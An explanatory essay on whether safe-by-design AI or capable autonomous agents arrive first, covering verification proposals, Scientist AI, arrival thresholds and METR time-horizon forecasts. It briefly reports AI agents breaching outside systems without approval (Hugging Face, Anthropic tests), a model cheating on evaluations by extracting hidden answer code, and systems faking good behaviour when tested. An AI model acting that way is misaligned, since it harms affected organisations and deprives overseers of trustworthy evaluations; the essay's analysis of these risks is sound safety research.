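# Safe-by-design AI versus capable autonomous AI: which arrives first

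## Safe-by-design AI, autonomous AI and why their order matters

Safe-by-design AI is AI whose developers choose its architecture or training so that they can argue for a stated safety property before anyone deploys it. Developers usually build a system first, then test it and add safeguards. Capable autonomous AI means AI agents that complete long, valuable tasks in real computer systems or the physical world with little human supervision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it pursues goals and the range of actions open to it. A highly intelligent system with almost no way to act therefore has very little agency.

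Companies at the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time) are building and selling agents. General-purpose AI with a built-in safety argument exists so far only as a handful of research programmes. A system could be both an agent and safe by design, and some researchers hope to build one. The question of which arrives first is whether the world will get capable agents without such an argument before it gets a system that has one and can do comparable work.

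### One grid, two routes

Suppose the operator of a national electricity grid wants an AI to run its control room. Supply has to match demand second by second, power lines overheat when they carry too much current, and switching operations done in the wrong order can black out a region.

On the first route, the operator licenses a general agent from a frontier company, which has trained it on human text and then by rewarding good results. The company's engineers test the agent on simulated storms and generator failures, pay outsiders to provoke it into bad behaviour (red-teaming), and patch whatever they find. After installation, people and other software watch the agent's actions and step in when something looks wrong. This can work well for a long time, but testers find only the failures they look for or stumble on. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024)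 that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release.

On the second route, the operator first writes a specification, which states precisely which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that no line ever exceeds its rated load and that the chance of any hospital losing power in the next hour stays below, say, one in ten million. An AI may then propose any switching plan, but the plan takes effect only once a person or program has shown that it meets the specification. The strongest way to show this is formal verification, which means proving with machine-checked mathematics that a model of the system satisfies the specification. The proof protects the real grid only so far as the model is accurate. A program called a proof checker reads the finished proof and confirms that every step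 follows from the rules of logic. Checking the proof requires no knowledge of electricity, and the operator need not trust the AI that wrote it.

Both operators could write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first operator's case would rest mostly on test results and the monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues want more than that above some level of risk. They would require developers to make a positive, quantitative case for safety, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already must.

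The second route also has drawbacks. The gate will block some good plans because nobody could establish the bound in time, and on a grid, doing nothing can cause a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty with self-driving cars, which nobody can safely switch off while they are moving, and conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup controller. The grid operator therefore has to verify two controllers, or at least the AI's plans and a simple fallback.

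### Where the question comes from

Doubt about the second route predates the current proposals for it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Goertzel very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would stay close to its initial goal. He thought such a proof might be possible for a fictitious design that needs impossible amounts of computation, and that even a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

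Three years later, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, claimed that proof would soon be feasible and that it was the only path to controllable AGI. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. They want every deployed AGI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. An AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. The scheme relies on proofs being quick to check, even though finding them can be extremely hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the permitted length. One verifier for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

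Their argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem: any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

This step is sound for a fully described finite machine, because either some sequence of inputs breaks the property or a proof, perhaps an astronomically long one, rules that out. But no engineer has a full description of a national grid, with its weather and its customers, so a proof may be missing there because the description is too thin to settle the matter. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that none exists. The argument still supports a point about confidence. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns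 out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to think so, and they note that an intelligent adversary can manufacture evidence but not a valid proof of a falsehood.

The 2023 proposal also needs a global industry standard under which powerful hardware will not run code that lacks a proof, so success in the laboratory would not be enough to bring it about. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that one of their routes, in which an AI turns its own black-box knowledge into verifiable code, may need an AI already at AGI level. Some researchers think that would be too late. In the other route, a second AI does the conversion by studying the first one's neural network from outside.

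By 2024 both men had endorsed a milder claim as co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Four of the paper's 17 co-authors credit the Bletchley summit on AI safety with showing them how similar their research agendas were. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines guaranteed safe AI as a system with a quantitative safety guarantee derived from a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper recommends a portfolio that includes ordinary testing, and acknowledges that its approach may not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee. It also argues that partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote kill switches, would be worth having even if the ambitious versions fail. It lists power grids among the infrastructure these methods could help secure.

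Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and another of the 17, then took a different approach. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate what is true rather than to imitate people or pursue goals. They foresee it serving as a tool for scientists, as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it estimates the potential harm to be above a threshold, and as an aid in building still smarter AI safely. On 3 June 2025 LawZero (2025) announced its launch in Montréal as a nonprofit that would be free of market and government pressure, with Bengio as president. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that it started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million.

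The mathematics followed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's announcement of that paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal safety case that rests on assumptions, and disclaims any absolute guarantee. The argument concerns one danger, that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or the larger agents that someone might build on top of the predictor. Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for a good deal more, so comparing forecasts of "safe-by-design AI" requires checking which of the two standards each forecaster has in mind.

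### Why the order might matter

If people can repair early mistakes, it matters much less whether safe-by-design AI or capable autonomous AI arrives first. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence for quantified safety. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The example does support quantified safety, but people built bridges before they had the theory, and engineers could learn from the failures because a fallen bridge does not prevent anyone from building a better one. Anyone who thinks the order matters for AI has to explain why AI is unlike bridges in this respect.

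The order matters partly because AI systems can help to build their successors. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that once AI is as competent at AI research as human researchers are, progress to much more powerful systems will be fast and will probably escape our control. Any flaws in the agents doing that research could then pass into the systems they design, leaving little time for inspection. In April 2026 Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that using untrusted AI to design the next generation was the most dangerous bet the companies were on track to make. He worries that good behaviour under test may be pretence, because current systems often recognise when people are testing them. If a trustworthy system came first, researchers could use it for the same design work, which is the third use that Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

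People who want safety proofs are counting on capable AI to write most of them, so progress in general capability brings both safe-by-design AI and autonomous AI closer. Dalrymple and colleagues think the proof-writing AI could be fairly safe, because it would be trained on mathematics and computer science, interact only with a theorem prover, and have no access to the outside world. If they are right, verification can benefit from AI progress without waiting for dangerous agents. But if verifying real systems requires broad knowledge of the world, safe-by-design AI will almost inevitably arrive late, because it will have to wait for those agents.

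The other explanation is dependence. Suppose the grid operator has run its agent for five years. It has let most of the control-room staff go, electricity traders have written their software around how the agent behaves, and new wind farms rely on switching faster than any person can manage. If the operator finds a flaw at that point, it still can't switch the agent off. This can happen without anyone being reckless. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio calling the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", and Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. Aguirre expects AI systems controlled by a few giant companies to take over large parts of economic activity. These arguments are based on incentives and don't establish how quickly dependence sets in or how hard it would be to reverse.

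Aguirre's definition of AGI suggests that some of the dependence is avoidable. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from having all three at once. A grid controller needs autonomy and intelligence, but it doesn't need the generality to write legal briefs. An operator who buys a general agent anyway, perhaps because that is what the frontier companies sell, takes on the dangerous combination without benefiting from its generality.

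The order in which they arrive could also affect politics. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments would find it easier to agree on limits for dangerous agents if they could get many of the same benefits safely. For example, a ban on unproven grid agents would require governments to give up much less if a proven one were already on the market.

### Two replies

A safe design that comes second may still be useful, because it can be added to systems already running. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can be applied however the underlying AI was made, so long as the verifier can pass or reject its output. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduces the guardrail to one question, whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm, which a system can answer without having goals of its own. The grid operator could keep its agent, put the guardrail between the agent and the switches, and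 later replace the agent with one built on the same honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues call their plan for this "anytime preparedness". They work on short-term and long-term solutions in parallel, so that something better is ready whenever it is needed.

The strength of this reply depends on how late the guardrail arrives. A guardrail stops only the actions that pass through it, someone has to install it, and it does nothing about a successor system that the agent has already helped to design. Wiblin reports the critics' objection that frontier capabilities advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that he cannot accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe and sees no better path, so it would be irrational not to try. This is a strong reason to fund the work, but it is not evidence about when the work will be finished.

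The second reply is that ordinary alignment may prove good enough. Alignment here means training a system to do what people intend, with testing and monitoring to catch failures. If that works, the grid operator on the first route avoids the disaster even without the proof. Society already accepts imperfect assurance. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that aviation settles for keeping catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, and that a complete guarantee for AI is out of reach because nobody can specify every unacceptable behaviour in advance. Goertzel's doubts also support this reply. If proofs about real AGI are unobtainable, good alignment is the best anyone will get.

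Bengio and colleagues, however, argue that misalignment becomes both more likely and more severe as capability grows. A more capable system is better at finding loopholes in its instructions and at hiding that it has found them. If so, an operator whose agent has run the grid for ten years without incident has learned a fair amount about that agent but much less about the stronger one that replaces it. How much it matters which kind of AI arrives first depends heavily on whether a good record carries over from one generation of agents to the next, which is an empirical question. Someone who expects it to carry over can worry less about safe-by-design AI arriving late.

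## Deciding what counts as arrival

Which kind of AI arrives first depends on the forecaster's arrival thresholds. An arrival threshold is the observable condition, fixed in advance, that a kind of AI must meet to count as having arrived. The forecaster has to fix one for each kind before the question has an answer. Two forecasters who agree about everything that has happened so far in 2026 can still disagree about which kind came first if their thresholds differ. One might put safe-by-design AI first, because LawZero published a design with a mathematical safety argument on 2 July and nobody has yet shown an AI that meets the usual definitions of general AI. The other might not count a design until people can use it, and so put agents first.

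### Thresholds for safe-by-design AI

The easiest threshold to meet is a published design with a conditional proof. This requires a precise description of the system and a proof that a stated safety property follows from stated assumptions, so that other people can check the reasoning. LawZero's paper provides both for one danger, hidden goals in the predictor, and so met the threshold on 2 July 2026.

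To count as a working prototype, a system has to run, and its developers must have tested the assumptions behind the proof. In July LawZero was still proposing experiments to test them. Some people might accept working tools instead. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into a programme to build such tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's open-source toolkit should let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software and models faster than human teams can. The status of this threshold is therefore in dispute, but because a toolkit for building safe systems is not itself a safe system, the stricter reading seems better.

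A guaranteed system in one real domain would be an AI that someone outside the laboratory relies on, with a quantitative guarantee for the job it does. If neither a proof nor a sound upper bound on the probability of harm is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Forecasters should decide beforehand whether an estimate is enough, because eventual convergence alone doesn't show how far off the current estimate is.

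ARIA hopes to demonstrate guarantees in a field such as secure software, grid balancing, supply chains or clinical trial design. One of its teams, SAILS, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and has built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. It is now working with companies to build and test products, but is still some way from having a guaranteed system in use.

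A general system close to the frontier would do most of the work that the best agents do, with a safety argument that holds at that level of capability. "Close" should be defined by a number, such as no more than a year behind on an agreed set of tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and ARIA is not trying to. It dropped an earlier plan to invest in specialised AI systems and put the effort into its toolkit instead.

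Adoption for most high-risk uses is the hardest threshold to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a technical solution is not enough unless people implement it globally. Cost and law could delay adoption for years after the engineering works.

### Thresholds for autonomous AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If a day means eight working hours, agents have therefore passed the threshold of completing day-long software tasks half the time. That success rate is useful in programming, where someone can run the code and discard the failures, but it would be far too low for controlling a power grid.

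Another threshold is met when an agent breaks into or alters someone else's system without a person approving the step. An agent can do this without finishing anything its developer wanted. OpenAI (August 2026) concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

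People disagree about whether AI has automated AI research because they mean different things by "automated". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. This automates tasks, but a stricter threshold would require AI to carry out whole projects, from choosing the question to checking the result, without people directing the work.

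Forecasters usually take their definition of general AI from a forecasting platform. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has two questions on when general AI will arrive, and both are still open.

In the table, the headings give the status of each threshold and each cell names the kind of AI that came first.

| | Day-long software tasks (met by May 2026) | Unsupervised action on outside systems (met by July 2026) | Automated AI research (disputed) | General AI on Metaculus (not met) |
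|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published design with conditional proof (met 2 July 2026)** | Autonomous | Disputed | Safe-by-design | Safe-by-design |
| **Working prototype (disputed)** | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Guaranteed system in one real domain (not met)** | Autonomous | Autonomous | Disputed | Open |
| **General system close to the frontier (not met)** | Autonomous | Autonomous | Disputed | Open |
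| **Adoption for most high-risk uses (not met)** | Autonomous | Autonomous | Disputed | Open |

The answer changes within the top row. Agents were completing day-long tasks before LawZero published its proof, but the proof came before OpenAI's research intern and before any general AI that meets Metaculus's criteria. If the measure is unsupervised action, the order depends on which incident counts. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days after LawZero's publication, while Anthropic's tests go back to the spring.

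Which pair of thresholds to compare depends on why the order matters. If the concern is that agents will design their own successors, the relevant thresholds are the automation of whole AI research projects and a general safe-by-design system close to the frontier. Neither has been met, so their order can still be forecast. Adoption is the better measure for someone worried about dependence on agents.

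### How forecasters define general AI

A Metaculus user called Anthony (2020) opened the easier of the site's two questions in January 2020. Its older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human
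- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous sentences
- match the 75th percentile of students on an SAT mathematics paper, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus now calls this "weakly general AI".

The question's detailed conditions could determine when it resolves. The system's training data cannot include ten or more SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than that. The question resolves on a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, and a company whose model could pass may see no reason to spend time on an old Atari game. So the fact that the question is still open is only weak evidence that no existing system could do the required tasks.

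Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the wording of the harder question, which requires a system to complete tasks that at least some humans can do. The tasks include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions and average at least 90% on a set of questions from many academic fields.

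This definition is both too strict and too loose, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Robotics lags behind other capabilities, so an AI might do remote jobs or help with scientific research and still fail the model car test. But the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific insight, so an AI might also pass and be unable to do most remote jobs. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, addresses the same doubt. Its creator will judge whether the system that satisfies Metaculus's criteria deserves to be called AGI. Another Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies Metaculus's criteria, so it adds a second group of forecasters using the same definition.

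The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is the most informative of the three definitions for the grid operator, because an AI that met it could do the control-room staff's jobs, whereas one that passed Metaculus's easier test might be useless there.

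A majority of the institute's panel decides whether AGI has arrived, which makes the forecasts easy to misread. Panelists who forecast that vote are predicting other people's opinions, and their answer can differ from the probability they would give to AGI arriving. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake of confusing the two in readings of the same panel's answers.

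### Questions about the order itself

None of those three definitions mentions safety. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* does ask about the order directly, namely whether somebody will solve the control problem before "weak" AGI. *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 Metaculus essay, explains that the control problem includes alignment and other methods, such as restricting an AI's actions. The question resolves "no" if somebody solves the problem after AGI but before superintelligence. The essay measures AGI by the four-part test with the Atari game, so the deadline is the earlier of Metaculus' two milestones.

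"Solved" doesn't match any of the five safe-by-design thresholds. A solution would require far more than a conditional proof or a guaranteed grid controller, yet someone could solve the problem on paper without building anything close to the frontier. Because the question requires a complete solution by an early deadline, it could resolve "no" even if guaranteed systems already run several industries, or if a safe general system arrives a month after weak AGI. The forecast therefore doesn't cover safe-by-design AI in general.

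Other questions sound similar but measure something else. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) concerns aligning superintelligence and has a deadline of 30 June 2027. OpenAI could make the announcement and be wrong, and a solution from another laboratory wouldn't count. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* concerns agreement on a plan for safe development, but its author will judge this a year after AGI arrives, mainly by asking three leading AIs.

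### Errors in comparing the two

LawZero's proof is research, whereas the agents that companies already sell are products. Comparing the two is usually less fair than comparing research with research or products with products. It can still be the right comparison, because agents can do damage during a laboratory test, as they did at Hugging Face, while a safe design protects nobody until someone installs it. A forecaster who makes this comparison should explain why.

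LawZero describes its predictor as a scientist rather than an agent, but a predictor without goals isn't necessarily safe. It can still be wrong, and LawZero's safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. In the wider design, separate code carries out actions such as searching and using tools, so the system as a whole still acts. A saboteur might also ask an honest predictor which switching sequence would black out the most hospitals, and safety would then depend on the guardrail withholding the answer.

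Another error is to treat a proof about a model as a proof about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model of the world to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should also overapproximate, allowing for more outcomes than can really occur so that any error is on the cautious side. A proof checker can't verify whether the model meets these requirements. They also advise engineers to assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI will create new ones. Suppose electricity traders change their habits once an AI runs the grid. The proof remains valid for their old habits, but it no longer shows that the hospitals are protected. A threshold for a guaranteed system should therefore require both the proof and evidence that the model fits its domain.

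People also change thresholds, sometimes for good reasons. ARIA first planned to demonstrate guaranteed AI in cyber-physical settings, where software controls physical equipment. It then cancelled the second round of funding for those projects, and in May 2026 it refocused its plans on cybersecurity, because frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. This may well be a better use of the money. But a forecaster whose prediction was about a power grid shouldn't count a verified piece of security software as success, since a program is much easier to model completely than a grid.

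The threshold for autonomous AI can also change after a system meets it. Once a system passes Metaculus's tests, many people will probably decide that the tests never captured general intelligence, and they may be right. They should still record when a system met the old threshold and list the new one beside it. If they redefine the old threshold instead, nobody can check the original forecast.

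## Estimating when capable autonomous AI arrives

Agents can already complete day-long software tasks about half the time, so the open question is when they will complete longer ones. A working month, roughly 167 hours, is a useful threshold because it is long enough for a small research project, or for writing and testing new switching software for a power grid. Most estimates of when agents will reach that threshold start from METR's time horizons, so they share that measurement's faults.

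### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

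METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task, generally with the same instructions and tools that the people had. Software scores the results, and reviewers go through any runs that look like cheating. To turn the scores into a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that links the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here a rises with the model's ability, and b determines how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Success is 50% when a − b·log₂ t is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). Success is 80% when that expression is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter. The gap is about two doublings for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in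 AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at four hours.

A 16-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the agent with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than a person who already knows the code.

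### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table's first five rows come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and those for Mythos Preview come from METR's later measurements.

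| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
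| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The January figures in the table predate the correction. It has little effect on forecasts, since a 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress.

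The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are very few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls, so the confidence interval widens. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

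Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

METR has since widened its methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) spent ten working days testing whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The five tasks included a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that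 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Its new task set contains much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Choosing a doubling time

METR's January release gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on the year the trend line starts: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

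The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though most of the models were the same.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Fithian relaxed that assumption, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models were crossing the easier range in 2024, which may explain why the estimated doubling time was as short as 89 days.

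The later models suggest otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about 13 months later, which is four doublings, or one every 3.3 months. Even the low end of its interval implies a doubling every 4.2 months.

The doubling time is also more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and if it did, that could also change the doubling time.

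The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, provides a rougher check. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that frontier models gain 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate and 16.4 by OpenAI's. By that rule, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

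Four months is therefore the best central value. A forecaster who expects the fastest trend to continue would use 89 days, and one who thinks the speed-up since 2024 is temporary would use seven months.

### Working out a date

With a doubling time and a starting point, the date follows from one formula:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The horizon has to double about 3.4 times to go from 16 hours to 167 (log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4). The table starts from Mythos Preview's evaluation in March 2026 and repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's interval and for the 80% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

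| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 10 months, January 2027 | 13.5 months, May 2027 | 24 months, March 2028 |
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 4.3 | 12.5 months, April 2027 | 17 months, August 2027 | 30 months, September 2028 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 1.6 | 5 months, August 2026 | 6.5 months, September 2026 | 11 months, February 2027 |
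| 4 hours (80% success) | 5.4 | 16 months, July 2027 | 21.5 months, January 2028 | 38 months, May 2029 |

Uncertainty about the doubling time moves the central forecast by 14 months, and uncertainty about the starting point moves it by nearly as much. If a later measurement from METR's new tasks is available, its value and date should replace the starting point in the formula.

Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, and even 80% would be too low for unattended work on a grid. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one, most of them very short.

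The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which would be wrong if AI speeds up its own development. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the central forecast would fall from 13.5 months to 12. The effect is small because only 3.4 doublings remain, and it would be larger for a more distant target. The forecast could instead be too early, because it assumes that companies keep training and releasing models, and OpenAI has already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

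### What the laboratories measure in their own work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. Research work inside AI companies is a better test of whether the dates hold for real work, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the unaided success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

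These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates in each month, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's work of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's rate. Both horizons are much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Mythos Preview that March, but Mythos Preview is a different company's model.

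Part of the gap arises because METR bases its times on generally skilled professionals. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may finish a METR task as much as ten times faster. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which at four months each would move the central forecast from May 2027 to June 2028. A month-long task is 6.2 doublings from OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes in October, which gives November 2028 at four months per doubling and May 2029 at the five months that OpenAI's own figures imply. AI therefore seems more likely to reach 50% success on month-long research tasks in a real laboratory in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027.

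The same fit shows little growth in the 80% horizon, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These values deserve little weight alone, because two success rates can't test the shape of a curve and both values lie well outside the range of the data. But Naam, working from a longer series, also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He puts it at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at nine. The agents seem to be completing more of the long tasks without becoming reliable on the short ones. A forecast for work that nobody will check should account for that slow growth.

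OpenAI's figures also have a flaw. The company acknowledges, according to iXBT, that staff may give models different tasks as the models improve. If researchers now give agents harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who work on pre-training said they had developed a few solutions together with the agents. Like the "research intern" of September, these agents automate tasks but not whole projects.

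Anthropic's evidence is more dramatic, but outsiders can check less of it. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates almost no weight because people had answered with little thought, and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

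Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one sooner. METR's central estimate is that the company has about reached that threshold. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Naam points out that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it.

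The index figures behind the four-month doubling time run into the autumn of 2026, so they already include some of whatever acceleration has occurred. A forecaster therefore shouldn't halve the doubling time because of this report alone. The report does make it more likely that doubling times will shrink further. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress at Anthropic, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

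### Whether businesses are using agents

If agents could do long, valuable tasks reliably, companies would probably buy a lot of their work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

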